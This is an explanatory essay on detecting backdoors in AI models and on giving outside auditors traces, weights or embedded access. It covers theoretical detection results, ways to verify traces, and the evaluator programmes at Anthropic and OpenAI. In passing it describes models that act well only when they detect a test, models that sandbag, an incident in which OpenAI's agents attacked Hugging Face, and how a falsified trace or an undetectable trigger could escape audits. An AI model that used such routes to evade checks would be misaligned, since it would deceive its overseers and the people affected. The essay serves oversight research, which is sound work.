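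With unlimited computing time, the defender can win by learning. Let $d$ be the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. Suppose that $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million. The defender runs the function on about 200,000 random inputs and uses the results to predict its output on the suspicious input. At least 80% of the time, none of the 200,000 is among the altered inputs, so the prediction depends only on the original function's behaviour. The defender repeats this with fresh inputs, takes a majority vote of the predictions and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the actual output. With enough repeats, the error is about 0.15% by Christiano and colleagues' bound.

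In general the error is proportional to $d\varepsilon$, and no defender can improve on this by more than a constant factor. This defender therefore does better when the changed outputs are rarer, even though rarity defeats random testing. An attacker who may change only a tiny share of outputs has to pick a function that is unusual for its class, and relearning removes what makes it unusual.

However, the best general prediction method takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random examples, then an efficient defender also exists. The converse is false, at least in an idealised setting where every program can consult a shared random function, so detecting a backdoor can be easier than learning the class.

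### Detection from the route alone

Decision trees are a more natural case in which detection is easy. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time and follows a branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If the input bits are uniformly random, at most one input in $2^{20}$, or about one in a million, reaches any given leaf 20 or more steps down. In a tree with at most 1,000 leaves, a random input therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of ending that far down.

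Suppose that the modified tree differs from the original on at most one input in $2^{40}$. On the trigger, the original takes $a$ steps and the modified tree takes $b$. Every other input that matches the trigger on the bits read in those steps gets the same two conflicting answers, so the trees differ on at least one input in $2^{a+b}$. Hence $a + b$ is at least 40. Since $a$ is almost always below 20, $b$ is almost always above 20. The defender only has to count the steps and flag any input that takes 20 or more.

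The number of steps is a very simple trace, but here it reveals a change that a billion random tests would almost certainly miss. Christiano and colleagues call a defence *mechanistic* if it uses how a function computes its answer rather than the function's outputs on other inputs.

They also describe an example from Thomas Read, a formula made of AND and OR gates that differs from a simpler formula on exactly one input, the trigger. If the formula is written in the obvious way, one part of it is almost never on, so a trace of that part would stand out on the trigger. But the formula can also be written so that its outputs are identical and every gate receives each pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time, in which case a gate-by-gate trace shows nothing unusual. Whether a trace reveals a rare route can therefore depend on how the developer divided the network.

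If certain cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all reasonably small circuits. The defender has the full description of the function, so even access to the weights doesn't guarantee detection in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their hard example, though a trained network may well be hard to read in a looser sense. They suggest giving the defender information about how the function was produced, because one extra piece of such information makes detection easy in their example. That is a decent argument for showing auditors the training data and earlier versions of a model as well as the final weights.

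The positive results assume a random trigger, which limits what they show about models that behave well only when they detect a test. The cues those models detect come from the training data and the model's design rather than a random draw. A defence based on relearning might also learn the same bad behaviour again. Christiano and colleagues therefore put more hope in mechanistic defences, though they admit that few examples exist.

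In concurrent work, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) studied a defender that has only query access and must return a good answer for the input instead of flagging it. They found efficient methods for functions that are nearly linear or nearly polynomial. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defender exists for Boolean formulas in general.

### What a trace adds, and how to check one

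A trace that recorded which modules ran would show whether the chatbot checked each dose, at least for the questions on record. It would also show when a question took a rare route, even if the answer looked ordinary. The developer could record traces during real use, so nobody would have to design a realistic test. In the service described above, a module that acts on one question in a million would turn up about 100 times a day.

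For expert layers, such a log would take little storage, because the choice of experts in a layer of gpt-oss-20b fits into two bytes per token. The log would record the gate's decisions exactly, but not what the experts computed. Sketches would add the modules' outputs, though only for modules with enough effective weight. A network like those of Weiss and colleagues produces its layout in normal operation.

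Some evaluators already get another kind of trace, the model's raw *chain of thought*, which is the text it writes while working towards an answer. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had this access when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The text can reveal a plan, but it doesn't list modules or connections, and the network can compute things that never appear in it.

An auditor also needs some assurance that a trace describes what happened. The most direct check is to run the computation again:

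- The developer first commits to the traces, for example by publishing a hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file.
- The auditor then picks some traces at random.
- Someone the auditor trusts reruns those inputs on the same weights and compares the results, as with the fingerprints in *DiFR*, with some tolerance for numerical differences between machines.

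If 1% of the traces are false, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching one. But if a dishonest developer falsified only the traces of a module that acts on one input in a million, the auditor would need about 3 million checks for the same chance.

Rerunning shows that the recorded values occurred, but not that the answer depended on them. The checking module might have run and approved the dose while the answer reached the output through a connection missing from the trace. To test for this, the auditor can change the module's output from "approve" to "reject" and see whether the chatbot still recommends the dose. They can also silence every module listed as unused in the trace, which should leave the answer unchanged. Both tests require the weights, or a developer willing to run them under supervision.

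### What the weights settle

An auditor who has the weights can sometimes prove a claim for all inputs. For example, if every path from the dosage module to the output passes through the checking module, no dose can bypass it. The auditor could not prove this from outputs or traces, which cover only the inputs someone ran.

Transformers seldom allow such a simple proof, because the residual stream nearly always provides a path around any given part. The auditor then has to show that the network never *uses* that path, which is a claim about the routing rule. They can test this claim on any input by rerunning the model and altering parts of it. For a claim about all inputs, they must either rely on sampling or prove something about the rule, and nobody knows how to give such a proof for a large language model. Activations without the weights support even less, because they only show in detail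 what the network computed on the recorded inputs.

### Are outputs enough?

Auditors have *black-box access* when they can query a model and see its outputs but nothing inside it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known argument against relying on this kind of access. One reason to agree is that sampling works worst for behaviour that is rare or depends on whether the model detects a test, and the behaviour auditors worry about most may be of either kind. Another is that after an incident, auditors want to know which part failed and whether it could fail again elsewhere. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify rigorous claims about losing control of AI systems.

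*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs. It argues that this access carries fewer risks than deeper access, works for any model design, and gives results guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee seems too strong if a model can detect that it is being tested. Still, a harmful output is a fact about the system that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of its parts.

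Secrecy is a more practical objection. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shares it with evaluators and has them publish their evidence and conclusions.

Deeper access also takes time to use, so anyone who proposes giving auditors a trace of every computation should also plan who will read it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI. They had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

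Attribution graphs gave satisfying insight into only a minority of prompts, so an auditor with the weights of a large model would often fail to explain what it did. This is a good reason to be modest about what the weights add today, but a weaker reason to withhold them, because an auditor can silence a module or rerun a trace without a full explanation.

Experiments called *auditing games* test how much access helps auditors. Researchers plant a property in a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with a hidden objective, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) concerns models that deliberately perform below their ability. To isolate the effect of access, a game would have to give different auditors different access to the same model. It should also include models with nothing planted, since an auditor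 who reports a planted property in every model will never miss one. Results from a few teams can be due to luck. If five teams each have an even chance of success, all five will succeed about 3% of the time. A game can only measure how well auditors find the kinds of property that researchers know how to plant.

### What the embedded evaluators receive

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in outside evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same for his company. By mid-October six METR staff had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in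 public.

Even the fullest access on offer excludes customer data and the model's architecture. METR therefore can't draw its test inputs from real use, as the calculation for rare routes requires. It also can't check from the design which parts a model has or which of them connect, so this access can't support a claim like the one about the medical chatbot.

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR. The company is developing three tiers, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, in the lowest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Anthropic is also paying Accenture for its work as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already had a commercial partnership, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter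 against such ties.

METR's first results show the value and limits of this access. METR examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and compared the company's public claims with non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily check this judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

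OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company promised access to resources such as source code, training data and *checkpoints* (versions of a model saved at different stages of training), depending on the evaluation. The terms for each evaluator are narrower. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and the reporting by Mother Jones.

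| Evaluator | What it can examine | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to; publishing what they say needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
| METR | Checkpoints, recorded runs and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
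| Transluce | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests and many transcripts, for six weeks | OpenAI decides on requests for more; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's September promise.

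Most of this work concerns misbehaviour and whether OpenAI's tests and monitors would catch it. Checkpoints and recorded runs can support this work, and Apollo Research and METR could in principle use them to look for rare behaviour that appeared during training. Of the four organisations, only Goodfire has announced a task that centres on the models' internals, where claims about modules and connections could be checked. It plans to publish some of what it learns, but OpenAI's staff will read its findings first.
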